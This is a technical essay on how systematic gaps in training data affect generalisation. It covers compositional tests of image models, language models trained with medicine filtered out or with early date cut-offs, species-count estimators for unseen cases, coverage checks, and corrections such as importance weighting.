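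More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. With n = 3 and k = 1, Uselis and colleagues increased the training set from 7,500 images to 30,000 or more. Accuracy on seen combinations was nearly perfect, but on unseen ones it was still 60% to 80% lower. This is a particularly hard case, however, because when k = 1, every red shape might be a square and every blue one a circle. A model then cannot separate colour from shape using the training images, as with the black dogs and pale cats.

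Training on more combinations did help. Networks that had seen fewer than 10% of the combinations did no better than chance on new ones. Accuracy on new combinations reached 60% to 80% when the networks had seen between 25% and 75% of them, and exceeded 90% on most datasets when they had seen more than 75%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to decide which version of each network to keep.

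They also proved that far fewer combinations can be enough. Suppose a network represents each image as a list of numbers, and that concepts add in this representation, so that the representation of a red square is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". Write u for the representation. Then

u(blue, square) = u(blue, circle) − u(red, circle) + u(red, square)

Someone who has seen the three combinations on the right can calculate the one on the left. Their theorem states that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get every unseen combination right. With 1,000 colours and 1,000 shapes, 2,000 combinations would determine the other 998,000.

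The theorem assumes that the concept vectors are as independent as possible, jointly spanning 2n − 1 dimensions. The calculation can reach every combination only if the combinations in the training set also link all the values together. If red and blue occur only on squares and circles, and green and yellow only on triangles and stars, each value appears in two combinations, but no sum of known representations gives a red triangle.

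The main difficulty is that networks do not start with additive representations. In the experiments, their representations became strongly additive only after they had seen more than about 75% of the combinations, which left little to infer. A network might instead acquire this structure from earlier training on other data. Uselis and colleagues looked for it in CLIP and in DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on images without labels. With two combinations per value, the better of these models recognised some concepts, such as colour or background, with over 90% accuracy, but others much less accurately. All the pretrained networks did better than one trained from scratch, and all still improved when they saw more combinations.

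Two studies of CLIP's training data reach different conclusions about missing combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the photograph that matched a caption. In 17% to 44% of these tests, the training data contained each object but never all of them together. The models did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. Success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies. For an object seen a million times and one seen 100 times, that mean is 10,000. Raising it to about 32,000 would take 900 more images of the rare object or nine million more of the common one.

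*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a less favourable result. It measures how much more often two concepts occur together in the training data than they would by chance, and compares this with CLIP's accuracy at recognising one of them in a synthetic image containing both. The correlation was 0.97, with an accuracy gap of 14%, and larger models helped only a little.

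Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Wiedemer and colleagues searched collections of 1,000 and 5,000 photographs, and in the results they emphasise, a search succeeded if the right photograph was among the top ten. A model can often succeed by recognising each object separately, because few of the other photographs contain both objects. But to name an object correctly when it appears beside something unusual, a model must ignore an association it learned in training.

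Training data for physical simulations can also be varied yet leave out combinations. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast systems such as waves and turbulent fluids. Every training case paired slow change with a simple starting state, medium change with a medium one, or fast change with a complex one. Errors rose most when systems changed faster or slower than any in training, reaching up to seven or eight times those on familiar cases.

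Raising the share of complex cases reduced the error on familiar cases but increased the relative damage from unfamiliar ones. Part of that increase may be arithmetic, since the damage is measured relative to the error on familiar cases, which fell. But the new mix changed only the proportions of the three pairings already in the training data, so the other pairings were still missing.

### Language models without medicine, or without the twentieth century

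Experiments that remove data from language models' training sets have so far used fairly small models, but they remove whole subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from a large set of educational web pages but kept related material such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. The largest models trained on the filtered text scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not score noticeably worse in biology and other subjects.

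The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with scale. When Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. One reason may be that medical passages also occur in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations in English pages, even though its makers had selected English documents.

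Protein models show the same trend. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on non-viral protein sequences. The resulting deficit on viral proteins grew as model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

The gap can grow even while the filtered models improve. An unfiltered model improves faster because it has more medical text to learn from as its training set grows, while a filtered model can improve only through what other subjects have in common with medicine. Grammar and general biology carry over, but they are not enough to work out the dose of a drug. A drawing of a dog, by contrast, shares its outline with photographs of dogs, which may be why CLIP kept more of its ability on drawings than the filtered language models kept on medical exams.

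Ending the training data at a certain date also creates an absent region. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They then tested it on short descriptions of 2,344 historical events. TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events, whereas the probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model of similar size, changed little with the date of the event. More text from before 1913 would not fill this gap, because none of it could record later events such as the outcome of the First World War.

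Such a cut-off is hard to make complete because scanned old books contain modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' notes. Luo and colleagues report that another historical model, Talkie-1930, correctly named the person who was US president in 1936, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. When a model with a cut-off correctly states a later fact, leakage is usually a more likely explanation than successful prediction.

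Surprise is also weaker evidence of a clean cut-off than it seems. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off, reports that surprise was higher for accounts of later years in several models of older text, whether or not their training text ended in 1840. One of these models had been trained on a collection that contained the test work. Changes in vocabulary and subject may cause part of the rise. The same could be true of TypewriterLM, since descriptions of events after 1913 use more words that were rare or unknown before then.

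### Reasoning about tasks outside the training data

A model has to be given medical facts and historical events. Reasoning might be different, since someone who has learned a method can apply it to a new problem. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether this holds for models trained to write out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought.

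Each task applied two operations in turn to a string of letters, and the same operation could be used twice. One shifted every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. When the test used the same pairs of operations as training, the models got 100% of the full solutions right. For another test, the models trained on two shifts and on both orders of the mixed pair, but never on two moves. They solved 0.01% of the problems that required two moves. The written steps were correct, but the final answers were wrong.

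In the opposite case, the models were trained on the two operations in one order and tested on them in the other. They reached the right answer every time through steps that were all wrong, because they repeated the order from training and the order doesn't affect the result. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the problem lowered accuracy too.

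The models failed on a missing operation pair but learned it quickly when about 15 in every 100,000 examples in a further round of training used it. A region that is absent from the training data can therefore have a very different effect from one that is severely under-sampled, even if their sampling rates differ by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

Zhao and colleagues found similar behaviour in models trained from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and similar trends after fine-tuning two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same tasks. This partly answers the objection that small models may be a poor guide to large ones. But size may matter less here than the variety of the training data. Training on only two operations does little to make a model learn a general rule for combining them, and in the image experiments of Uselis and colleagues,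 networks generalised to new combinations only after they had seen many others. Commercial models are trained on a far wider range of tasks than these experiments include.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it cannot show that reasoning must fail on new tasks. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it states that

test error ≤ training error + 2B·TV

where B is the largest possible loss and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. This is an upper limit on the error, so it is compatible with perfect performance on the new tasks. Once TV reaches 0.5, the limit is at least B, which no model can exceed anyway.

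### Proofs that nobody had written

Recent mathematics is the strongest evidence that large models can go beyond the answers in their training data. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post that month, *The Mathocalypse*, discusses this proof and OpenAI's proof that L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. Both problems were open, so the model cannot have copied the proofs from published work.

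These results would be hard to explain if models could only repeat solutions they had seen. But an answer can be missing from the training data even when the data cover the region around it well. For example, a child who has learned to add can work out a sum that appears in no textbook. Complexity theorists have published work on the Unique Games Conjecture, and on proofs of hardness in general, for decades, so a model trained on that literature would have been exposed to the concepts and many of the methods. A proof may then be a new combination of familiar parts, as with CLIP and its photographs, though a far longer and more difficult one.

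Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction, which makes this explanation harder to accept. Whether the proof leaves the training distribution depends on how finely we divide it. The construction as a whole may resemble nothing in the literature even if all its steps are familiar, and every formal proof uses logical rules that occur in thousands of others. The explanation is therefore difficult to refute, because a defender can always choose a level at which the training data covered the parts.

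A proof checker may also give a model information that its original training text lacked. In the earlier example of a curve known only above 0.5, a learner that could propose values below 0.5 and find out which were correct could recover the rest of the curve without new examples from the original source. Mathematics allows this kind of trial and correction because a checker can reject a wrong proof even when nobody knows a right one, but medicine has no equivalent checker for most questions. If a company trains a model on the proofs that pass, the training distribution grows to include proofs that no person wrote.

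Outsiders cannot settle which explanation is right while the training data are undisclosed. Udandarao and colleagues could count concepts, and Wiedemer and colleagues could look for missing combinations, because the image sets they studied are public. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure precisely how far a test lies from the training data of a commercial model. We can be confident that the data did not contain a proof of an open problem, but they may have contained a similar construction under another name. Ge and colleagues also suggest that large models may be nearly well-specified for some kinds of reasoning, and we cannot tell from a successful proof whether the model succeeded for that reason or because its training data had broad coverage.

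Even with full access, a search for exact words can find a known theorem but easily miss the same idea in different notation or in another branch of mathematics. Researchers could learn more by filtering one branch out of the training text, or ending the text before a known breakthrough, and testing whether the model finds the missing methods itself. Today's models with early cut-offs are probably too weak for this. On a set of easy school science questions, mostly with four possible answers, TypewriterLM scored 43%, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model.

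## Can a systematic gap be found from the training data alone?

A training set contains no direct evidence of the cases it lacks, but if the data came from several overlapping sources, the repetitions give some indirect evidence. *Unknown Examples & Machine Learning Model Generalization* (Chung, Haas and colleagues, 2018), another version of the paper that introduced benign and malignant gaps, describes a method that uses these repetitions to estimate how many cases are missing and correct for them without any test data. The method can estimate how much of a source is still unseen, but learning anything about a systematic gap also requires an assumption about the target population that the training data cannot confirm.

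### Counting the cases that occur once

Suppose twenty people each list the technology companies they know. Another list will probably add few new names if nearly every company already appears on several lists, but it will probably add many if most companies appear on only one.

The Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, makes this precise. Let n be the number of records, counting repetitions, and let f₁ be the number of cases that occur exactly once. The estimated coverage is

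Ĉ = 1 − f₁/n

Coverage is the total probability of the kinds of case already in the sample, and f₁/n estimates the remaining probability, the missing mass. If we pick one of the n records at random and treat it as the last to arrive, it was new on arrival only if its kind of case occurs once in the whole sample. The chance of picking such a record is f₁/n, and the chance that the next record will be new should be about the same.

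To get from this probability to a number of missing cases, Chung and colleagues use Chao92, a formula for estimating how many species live in an area. If c is the number of distinct cases in the sample and f_i the number that occur i times, the estimated total is

D̂ = c/Ĉ + f₁·γ̂²/Ĉ

γ̂² = max{ (c/Ĉ)·Σ i(i−1)·f_i / (n(n−1)) − 1, 0 }

The first term would be enough if all cases were equally common, since if c cases made up a share Ĉ of the total probability, there would be c/Ĉ cases altogether. The variation term γ̂² estimates how unequal the probabilities are. If they are very unequal, the unseen cases tend to be rarer than the seen ones, so it takes more of them to make up the missing probability.

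Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records of 600 distinct cases, of which 300 occur once, 200 twice and 100 three times. The estimated coverage Ĉ is 1 − 300/1,000 = 0.7, so c/Ĉ is 600/0.7, or about 857. The sum Σ i(i−1)·f_i is 2·200 + 6·100 = 1,000. The expression for γ̂² then gives 857·1,000/999,000 − 1, or about −0.14, which is negative, so γ̂² is set to zero. The estimated total is therefore about 857 cases, of which about 257 are unseen.

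Now suppose that 500 of the 600 cases occur once and the other 100 occur five times each, which again makes 1,000 records. Coverage is 0.5, γ̂² is about 1.40, and the estimated total is 1,200 + 1,402 = 2,602. About 2,000 cases are unseen, and they account for 77% of all cases but only about half of the probability.

These estimates can be uncertain. In their earlier database paper, Chung and colleagues cite a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

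missing mass ≤ f₁/n + (2√2 + √3)·√(ln(3/ε)/n)

In the first example, the estimated missing mass is 30%, but the upper bound at 99% confidence is 64%. With 100,000 records and the same share of single occurrences, the bound would be 33%.

The sources also have to be numerous and independent. If someone adds an exact copy of the 1,000 records, no case occurs only once. Estimated coverage rises to 100% and the estimated number of unseen cases falls from 257 to zero, although nobody has collected anything new. If someone instead removes all the duplicates, every case occurs once, estimated coverage is zero, and the formula for unseen cases divides by zero. Many collections of images and text have been deduplicated in this way, so they have no useful duplicates left. A single contributor who supplies many records can also distort the estimate, because a person seldom lists the same company twice.

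### From a count to a corrected training set

A single total does not show where the missing cases lie, so Chung and colleagues sort the records by one feature, usually the one most strongly correlated with the label, and divide them into buckets. They add records to a bucket until its estimated coverage reaches a chosen threshold, then start the next. Parts of the feature's range with few repetitions end up in wider buckets. They then use the species formula to estimate the number of unseen cases in each bucket.

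They use these numbers in two ways. The first is to weight each training case by the estimated number of unseen cases around it. The second is to create that many synthetic cases in each bucket, by one of two methods:

- Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve over each observed case, adds the curves together and draws new cases from the result.
- SMOTE, a method for balancing classes of unequal size, picks a case and one of its nearest neighbours, then chooses a random value between the two for each feature. From players who are 200 cm and 204 cm tall and weigh 95 kg and 103 kg, it might create one who is 203 cm tall and weighs 97 kg.

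Both methods keep the synthetic cases close to real ones. Chung and colleagues chose them because badly placed synthetic cases could make the model worse.

### What the experiments found

For most of the experiments, Chung and colleagues paid crowd workers three cents per item to supply data and treated each worker as a separate source. They also simulated a skewed source with car fuel-consumption data that they describe as coming from three cities, drawing most of the training cases from one city and testing on all three. The table compares the test errors with those of a model fitted to the uncorrected data.

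| Task | Training records | Test data | Weighting | Synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players' height and weight | 471 | All 439 active players | Lowest error of any method | About the same |
| Film revenue from budget | 300 | Films from 1995 to 2015 | Much worse | Better |
| Technology companies' revenue from staff numbers | 2,722 | All the collected records | Worse | No worse |
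| College tuition from ranking | 300 | 220 colleges | Worse | Unclear |
| Car fuel consumption | Mostly one city | All three cities | Much worse | About the same |

The college result is unclear because the main text reports that the synthetic cases did at least as well as the uncorrected data, while a figure caption reports that the techniques did worse.

Weighting helped on only one of the five tasks. Chung and colleagues explain that the estimated counts can be inaccurate. Even with accurate counts, they note, giving rare cases extra weight may not correct the bias, and there may have been no bias to correct.

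On the car data, cases from kernel density estimation did reduce G_e, the difference between test and training error. The test error hardly changed, so the model predicted about as well as before, but its training error became a more accurate guide to its performance. This would help a modeller decide whether to trust the model.

A test on census records is harder to interpret. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and Chung and colleagues sampled the training data with a slight bias towards educated people. SMOTE improved a logistic regression considerably but did little for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Two existing methods that use the test inputs to correct for a shift did not help, and Chung and colleagues suspect that the training and test data were already similar. If so, SMOTE's gain cannot have come mainly from closing a systematic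 gap. The synthetic cases may instead have smoothed the training data.

They also withheld some colours from a training set of cat and dog photographs. This gap is harder for their method to fill, because interpolating between pictures of black dogs cannot produce a white one. Overall, they concluded that synthetic cases usually do little harm and often help a lot under covariate shift. They were more cautious in an earlier draft, which described cases where every technique failed and some where the corrected model was worse than the original.

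### Gaps that leave no trace

The Good–Turing estimate applies to further draws from the same source. Balocchi and colleagues define all species problems this way and note that the names of the species do not affect the answers. The estimate therefore measures the unseen share of the training distribution p'(x), but what matters for a systematic gap is the unseen share of the test distribution p(x).

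After 500 draws in the earlier example with 100 kinds of case, the average estimate and the true unseen share of the test distribution can be far apart, as shown below.

| Training process | Good–Turing estimate | True unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sampling | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Ten kinds drawn a tenth as often | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Ten kinds never drawn | 0.4% | 10.3% |

The estimate of what is missing falls as the systematic gap grows. If a process omits ten of 100 kinds, its sample has only 90 to cover, so it covers them sooner and looks more complete.

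The method can do better with an under-sampled region if the analyst knows something about the target. In the earlier survey of 1,000 households, about 33 of the 100 under-sampled offline households are still unseen after 10,000 draws, but applying Chao92 to the whole sample gives an estimate of only about six unseen households. If offline households are put in a separate bucket, it will contain about 110 records of 67 distinct households, about 37 of which appear only once. The estimated coverage of that bucket is about 0.67, so the estimated number of offline households is 67/0.67, or 100, which is correct.

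This calculation reveals a systematic gap because we know that the target population counts every household once. Without that knowledge, the repetitions would show only that the survey seldom reaches offline households, and those households might matter just as seldom in use. The basketball task is similar, since its target list includes each player once, whether star or reserve. We also need a column that records internet access to form the bucket. With only 1,000 draws, the bucket would contain about 11 records, and more than half the time none of them would repeat, so no estimate would be possible. If the survey is only online, the bucket is empty, and the Chao92 estimate levels off at a total of 900 households however many draws the survey makes.

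A case that appears only once in the training data can also wrongly suggest a systematic gap. Such cases are common in Feldman's long-tailed example, even though the sampling is fair. Giving them extra weight moves the training distribution away from the test distribution.

Chung and colleagues expect their method to work when the gap is systematic and the missing cases resemble the rarely observed ones, but not when a model needs extreme outliers. The resemblance condition is harder to meet. Small technology companies that appear on one list may well resemble those that appear on none. People who visit a clinic once in ten years are a poorer guide to people who never go, because the two groups may avoid doctors for different reasons. In the example of a line fitted to x² from inputs between 0.5 and 1, SMOTE would never create an input below 0.5.

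### When two explanations fit equally well

A better estimator would not remove the difficulty. Some models of datasets with missing values assume that the chance of a blank depends on the unseen value itself. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that every such model has a counterpart that fits the observed data exactly as well, but in which that chance depends only on values the analyst can see.

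The proof splits a fitted model into two factors. Write y_o for the observed values, y_m for the missing ones and r for the pattern of blanks. Then

p(y_o, y_m, r) = p(y_o, r)·p(y_m | y_o, r)

The observed data can test only the first factor. The second describes how the missing values are distributed among records with a given pattern of blanks, and it comes entirely from the modeller's assumptions. Molenberghs and colleagues keep the first factor and replace the second with p(y_m | y_o), which is the same for every pattern. The new model predicts the same observed data, but the blanks no longer depend on the missing values.

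Suppose we ask 100 people whether they support a proposal, and 45 say yes, 15 say no and 40 do not answer. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer, support is 75%. If supporters are twice as likely to answer as opponents, support is 60%, because 45 of 60 supporters and 15 of 40 opponents would then have answered. Both assumptions fit the answers perfectly. Asking a million people instead of 100 would give us more precise estimates of the three proportions, but it would not help us choose between the assumptions.

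Molenberghs and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a survey of 2,074 people before Slovenia's vote on independence from Yugoslavia. About a quarter left at least one of two questions unanswered, on whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Not voting would count as a no. Four models in which blanks depended on unseen answers fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the yes vote were 74.1%, 76.4%, 81.9% and 86.7%. All four have the same counterpart in which blanks depend only on observed answers, and its estimate was 89.2%.

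The actual result was 88.5%. The counterpart came closest, but nobody could have known that from the survey, and the vote does not show that the same assumption would work elsewhere. Without an assumption about the blanks, the survey could only place the yes vote between about 69% and 90%.

The theorem concerns blanks in existing records, and a simpler argument applies when whole cases are missing. For almost any target distribution p(x), we can set Zadrozny's selection probabilities, P(s=1|x), in proportion to p'(x)/p(x) and get exactly the observed training distribution, p'(x). This works as long as the ratio has an upper limit, so that no probability has to exceed 1. If 1.1% of the rows come from offline households, the sample may be a fair one from a town where 1.1% of households are offline or a skewed one from a town where 10% are.

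Researchers who count war deaths face the same problem when a death appears on no list. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) reanalysed four lists of civilians killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999, which together name 4,400 people. The American Bar Association's list has 1,528 names, Human Rights Watch's has 685, and 108 are on both. If a death's presence on one list is independent of its presence on the other, Human Rights Watch recorded the same share of all deaths as of those on the Bar Association's list, which is 108/1,528. The total is then 685 × 1,528/108, or about 9,691.

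An earlier analysis made a more complicated assumption about how all four lists overlap, which gives an estimate of 16,941. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the first assumption because the two organisations worked separately and covered similar areas, but they acknowledge that it may be somewhat wrong. If the odds of being on the Bar Association's list were 30% lower for people missing from the Human Rights Watch list, the total would be 12,942. They advise publishing no estimate if no assumption can be justified from what is known about the lists.

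The usual assumptions also rule out an absent region. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, describes the classic method as assuming that everyone has the same nonzero chance of being recorded. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming equal chances when they differ can bias the estimate in arbitrary ways.

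### What outside knowledge can supply

Known population totals are the most direct substitute for the missing evidence. If official figures put 10% of the town's households offline and the sample has 1.1%, we know the sample is skewed and by how much. The official vaccination count served this purpose for the online surveys described earlier. A full list of the target population is even better because it shows exactly who is missing. With the league's roster of 439 basketball players, for example, we don't need Chao92 to estimate how many players the sample missed.

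A dataset can have the right totals for each attribute but lack some combination of them. A sample might have the right number of women and of people under 40 but no women under 40. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, developed a way to search for such gaps. The analyst chooses the attributes that matter and a minimum number of records, often around 30. The algorithm then finds every combination of values that falls below the minimum even though each more general combination reaches it. If there are enough Hispanic people and enough widowed people but too few widowed Hispanic people, it reports that pair. It does not also list narrower groups, such as widowed Hispanic women, which must fall below the minimum too.

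Asudeh and colleagues applied this to records of 6,889 people from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They looked at sex, age group, race and marital status, and required at least ten records for each value or combination of values. Each value on its own met this minimum, but 65 combinations did not, and 19 of these involved only two attributes. The data contained two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended, so a model could easily learn to predict that all widowed Hispanic people will reoffend.

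They then tested whether a hole like this affects predictions. They set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in the data and trained decision trees with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the others. With none, accuracy on the 20 women was below 50%. It rose as they added more, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. With only 20 test cases, each person changes the accuracy by five percentage points, so the exact figures are rough. When they removed other groups, accuracy fell to 39% for women in the "other races" category but only to 59% for men in it, probably because the men were more like the people who remained.

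Someone still has to judge which missing combinations matter. Asudeh and colleagues rely on a human expert to choose the attributes and rule out combinations that are impossible or very unlikely, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. This judgment is even more necessary for images. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that 53.9% of the pairs of class and visual concept in CUB, a set of bird photographs, never occur in the training data. Many of those pairs may not exist in nature, since most species never have a red breast or a hooked beak.

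The number of combinations also grows very quickly with the number of attributes. Asudeh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can list all the holes in a reasonable time for every dataset, although theirs handled a million records with 17 attributes in under two minutes. For datasets with more attributes, they suggest searching only for holes defined by one or two attributes, which are the broadest and usually the most harmful.

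A coverage check finds regions with too few cases, whatever the reason. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pregnant people, who might make up 5% of the adults in a medical study. A fair sample could contain too few of them for an accurate model, and the check would report this benign gap just as it would a malignant one. In a very large dataset, a group can also pass the minimum and still be badly under-sampled. To tell a benign gap from a malignant one, the analyst again needs the group's share of the target population.

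Totals and coverage checks don't help with an attribute that nobody recorded. The Household Pulse survey still overestimated vaccination after weighting by education and race. Knowing how the data were collected can sometimes reveal what these checks miss. Shahbazi and colleagues describe a survey of teenage drug use that reaches only high school students. Anyone who knows this can tell that it omits dropouts and home-schooled teenagers, even if the dataset has no column for schooling. But they also point out that data scientists often work with "found data", which other people collected for other purposes, so they may lack this knowledge.

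## What repairs a systematic gap?

A team that knows something about the target population can often repair a systematic gap, and knowing more lets it repair more. Unlabelled target cases are usually the easiest information to get. For example, a hospital that wants to use a model developed elsewhere has its own patients' records long before it knows those patients' outcomes.

### Comparing the inputs

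To check whether the training inputs differ from the target inputs, we can pool equal numbers of both and train a classifier to tell which set each case came from. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than chance on new cases, so held-out accuracy well above 50% is evidence that they differ.

The classifier's output also gives the density ratio. Let s(x) be the probability it assigns to a case with input x having come from the training set. For an accurate classifier and equal pools, s(x) = p'(x)/(p'(x) + p(x)), and therefore

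p(x)/p'(x) = (1 − s(x)) / s(x)

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) compare hospitals this way in *The Data Addition Dilemma* because medical records have too many variables to estimate the two densities separately. They keep s(x) between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no ratio becomes extreme.

In the earlier town, offline households make up 10% of the population and 1.1% of the survey's rows. An accurate classifier gives an offline household about a 10% chance of having come from the survey, which yields the same density ratio of roughly 9 as before. But overall accuracy is only about 54%, because most target households are online and look just like those in the survey. Accuracy would be only 55% even if the survey included no offline households. A severe gap that affects a small group can therefore leave accuracy close to 50%, so the inputs that the classifier assigns to the target are worth inspecting.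 Because the classifier compares only inputs, it cannot detect a change in p(y|x).

### A worked case from computer security

Training sets for malware detectors often leave out the doubtful cases. A researcher might label a file malicious if at least ten antivirus programs flag it and benign if none does, which drops every file flagged by one to nine programs. *Detecting and Mitigating Sampling Bias in Cybersecurity with Unlabeled Data* (Thirumuruganathan, Deniz and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to find and repair such gaps when the deployment files have no labels.

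They built 10,000 combinations of training and deployment data from public malware collections. They measured detectors by F-score, which combines the share of flagged files that are malware with the share of malware that the detector flags. They called the sampling bias "malignant" if a detector fitted to the training data scored at least five points lower in deployment than one fitted to labelled deployment data. Chung and colleagues' definition, unlike this one, also counts harmless differences between the distributions as malignant.

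The researchers trained a logistic regression to distinguish training files from deployment files, and took an accuracy of 60% or more as a sign of bias. This test identified the malignant combinations with an F-score of 0.97 to 0.99. A test based on the distances between files did equally well. The results may overstate how well the logistic regression works, because the researchers used the same kind of classifier to construct some of the combinations.

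To repair the bias, they gave the deployment files provisional labels and retrained the detector on the training set plus the files with the most certain labels. In their best method, one detector learns from the training files and labels the deployment files. A second detector learns from those provisional labels and predicts the labels of the training files. Because the true labels of the training files are known, the second detector's errors show how well the labelling works, and the method uses those errors to improve the labelling.

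On one pair of Android collections, the method raised the F-score from 0.83 to 0.937, compared with 0.96 for a detector trained on labelled deployment data. Across four such pairs, it recovered between 82% and 85% of the average loss.

The method assumes that similar files have the same label. That is reasonable for a new variant of known malware, but it would fail for the white dog in the earlier example, where retraining on the confident label "cat" would reinforce the mistake. The repair was also weaker when some test files came from malware families in neither the training set nor the unlabelled set, recovering 12.4 of 22.7 points. It recovered 19.1 of 24.9 points when the unlabelled files resembled the test files but differed as much as possible from the training files.

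### Weighting the training cases

Importance weighting uses the density ratios directly. It multiplies the loss on each training case by p(x)/p'(x), so that cases the training process draws too seldom count for more. The expected weighted loss under the training distribution then equals the expected loss under the test distribution:

E_p'[ (p(x)/p'(x))·L ] = ∫ (p(x)/p'(x))·L·p'(x) dx

= ∫ L·p(x) dx = E_p[L]

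In the example of a straight line fitted to x², suppose again that the lower half of the interval contains a tenth of the training inputs but half of the test inputs. Cases in the lower half get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and cases in the upper half get 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. As the sample grows, the weighted fit approaches x − 1/6, the best line for the test inputs. Its error approaches 1/180, or about 0.0056, compared with 0.0101 for the unweighted fit.

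Weighting increases the variance, because a few heavily weighted cases now have a large influence on the line. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw² ≈ n / (0.1·5² + 0.9·(5/9)²) = 0.36n

A thousand cases from the skewed source are then worth about 360 fair ones. The table shows how quickly that number falls as cases from the lower half become rarer.

| Share of training cases from the lower half | Weight in the lower half | Effective size of 1,000 cases |
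|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 360 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 4 |

If the lower half is absent, it has no cases to weight. Every case from the upper half gets the same weight, 0.5, so the fitted line is still 1.5x − 0.542 and the test error is still 0.042. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the gap, because it depends only on how much the weights differ from one another. When they are all equal, it is n, as it would be for a fair sample. The average weight is a better check. It should be close to 1 if the training data cover the whole target distribution, and here it is 0.5 because they cover only half.

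Weighting also wastes data if the model already has the right form, as Ge and colleagues proved. If the true relation is a straight line, making up for this gap takes 2.8 times as much data with weights and 1.9 times as much without them.

Even for a misspecified model, the density ratios are the best weights only in very large samples. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, work this out for two groups whose outcomes differ by a constant, and a linear regression that does not include group membership. Let p' be a group's share of the training data and p its share of the target population. The group's best share of the total weight is approximately

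(p + η·p') / (1 + η)

where η is proportional to the noise variance and the number of coefficients, and inversely proportional to the sample size. Suppose the group makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target population, the regression has ten coefficients, and the noise variance and the difference between the groups both equal 1. The group should then get about 36% of the weight with 200 training cases and 46% with 1,000. Giving it the full 50% would remove more bias but add too much variance.

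### Why weights can stop mattering in large networks

Weights change the fitted line because no straight line can fit all the cases. A large neural network often can, and then it doesn't have to fit some cases worse to fit others better. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected networks early in training but that the effect faded as training continued.

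Researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs no longer depended clearly on the weights. They also took a majority vote over nine training runs for each of 17 weightings. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed about a given test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values.

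The usual loss function for classification helps to explain this. Once a network classifies a case correctly by a wide margin m, the loss on that case is about e^(−m). Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives

w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. Training can widen all the margins without limit, so this fixed difference matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan later formalized the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

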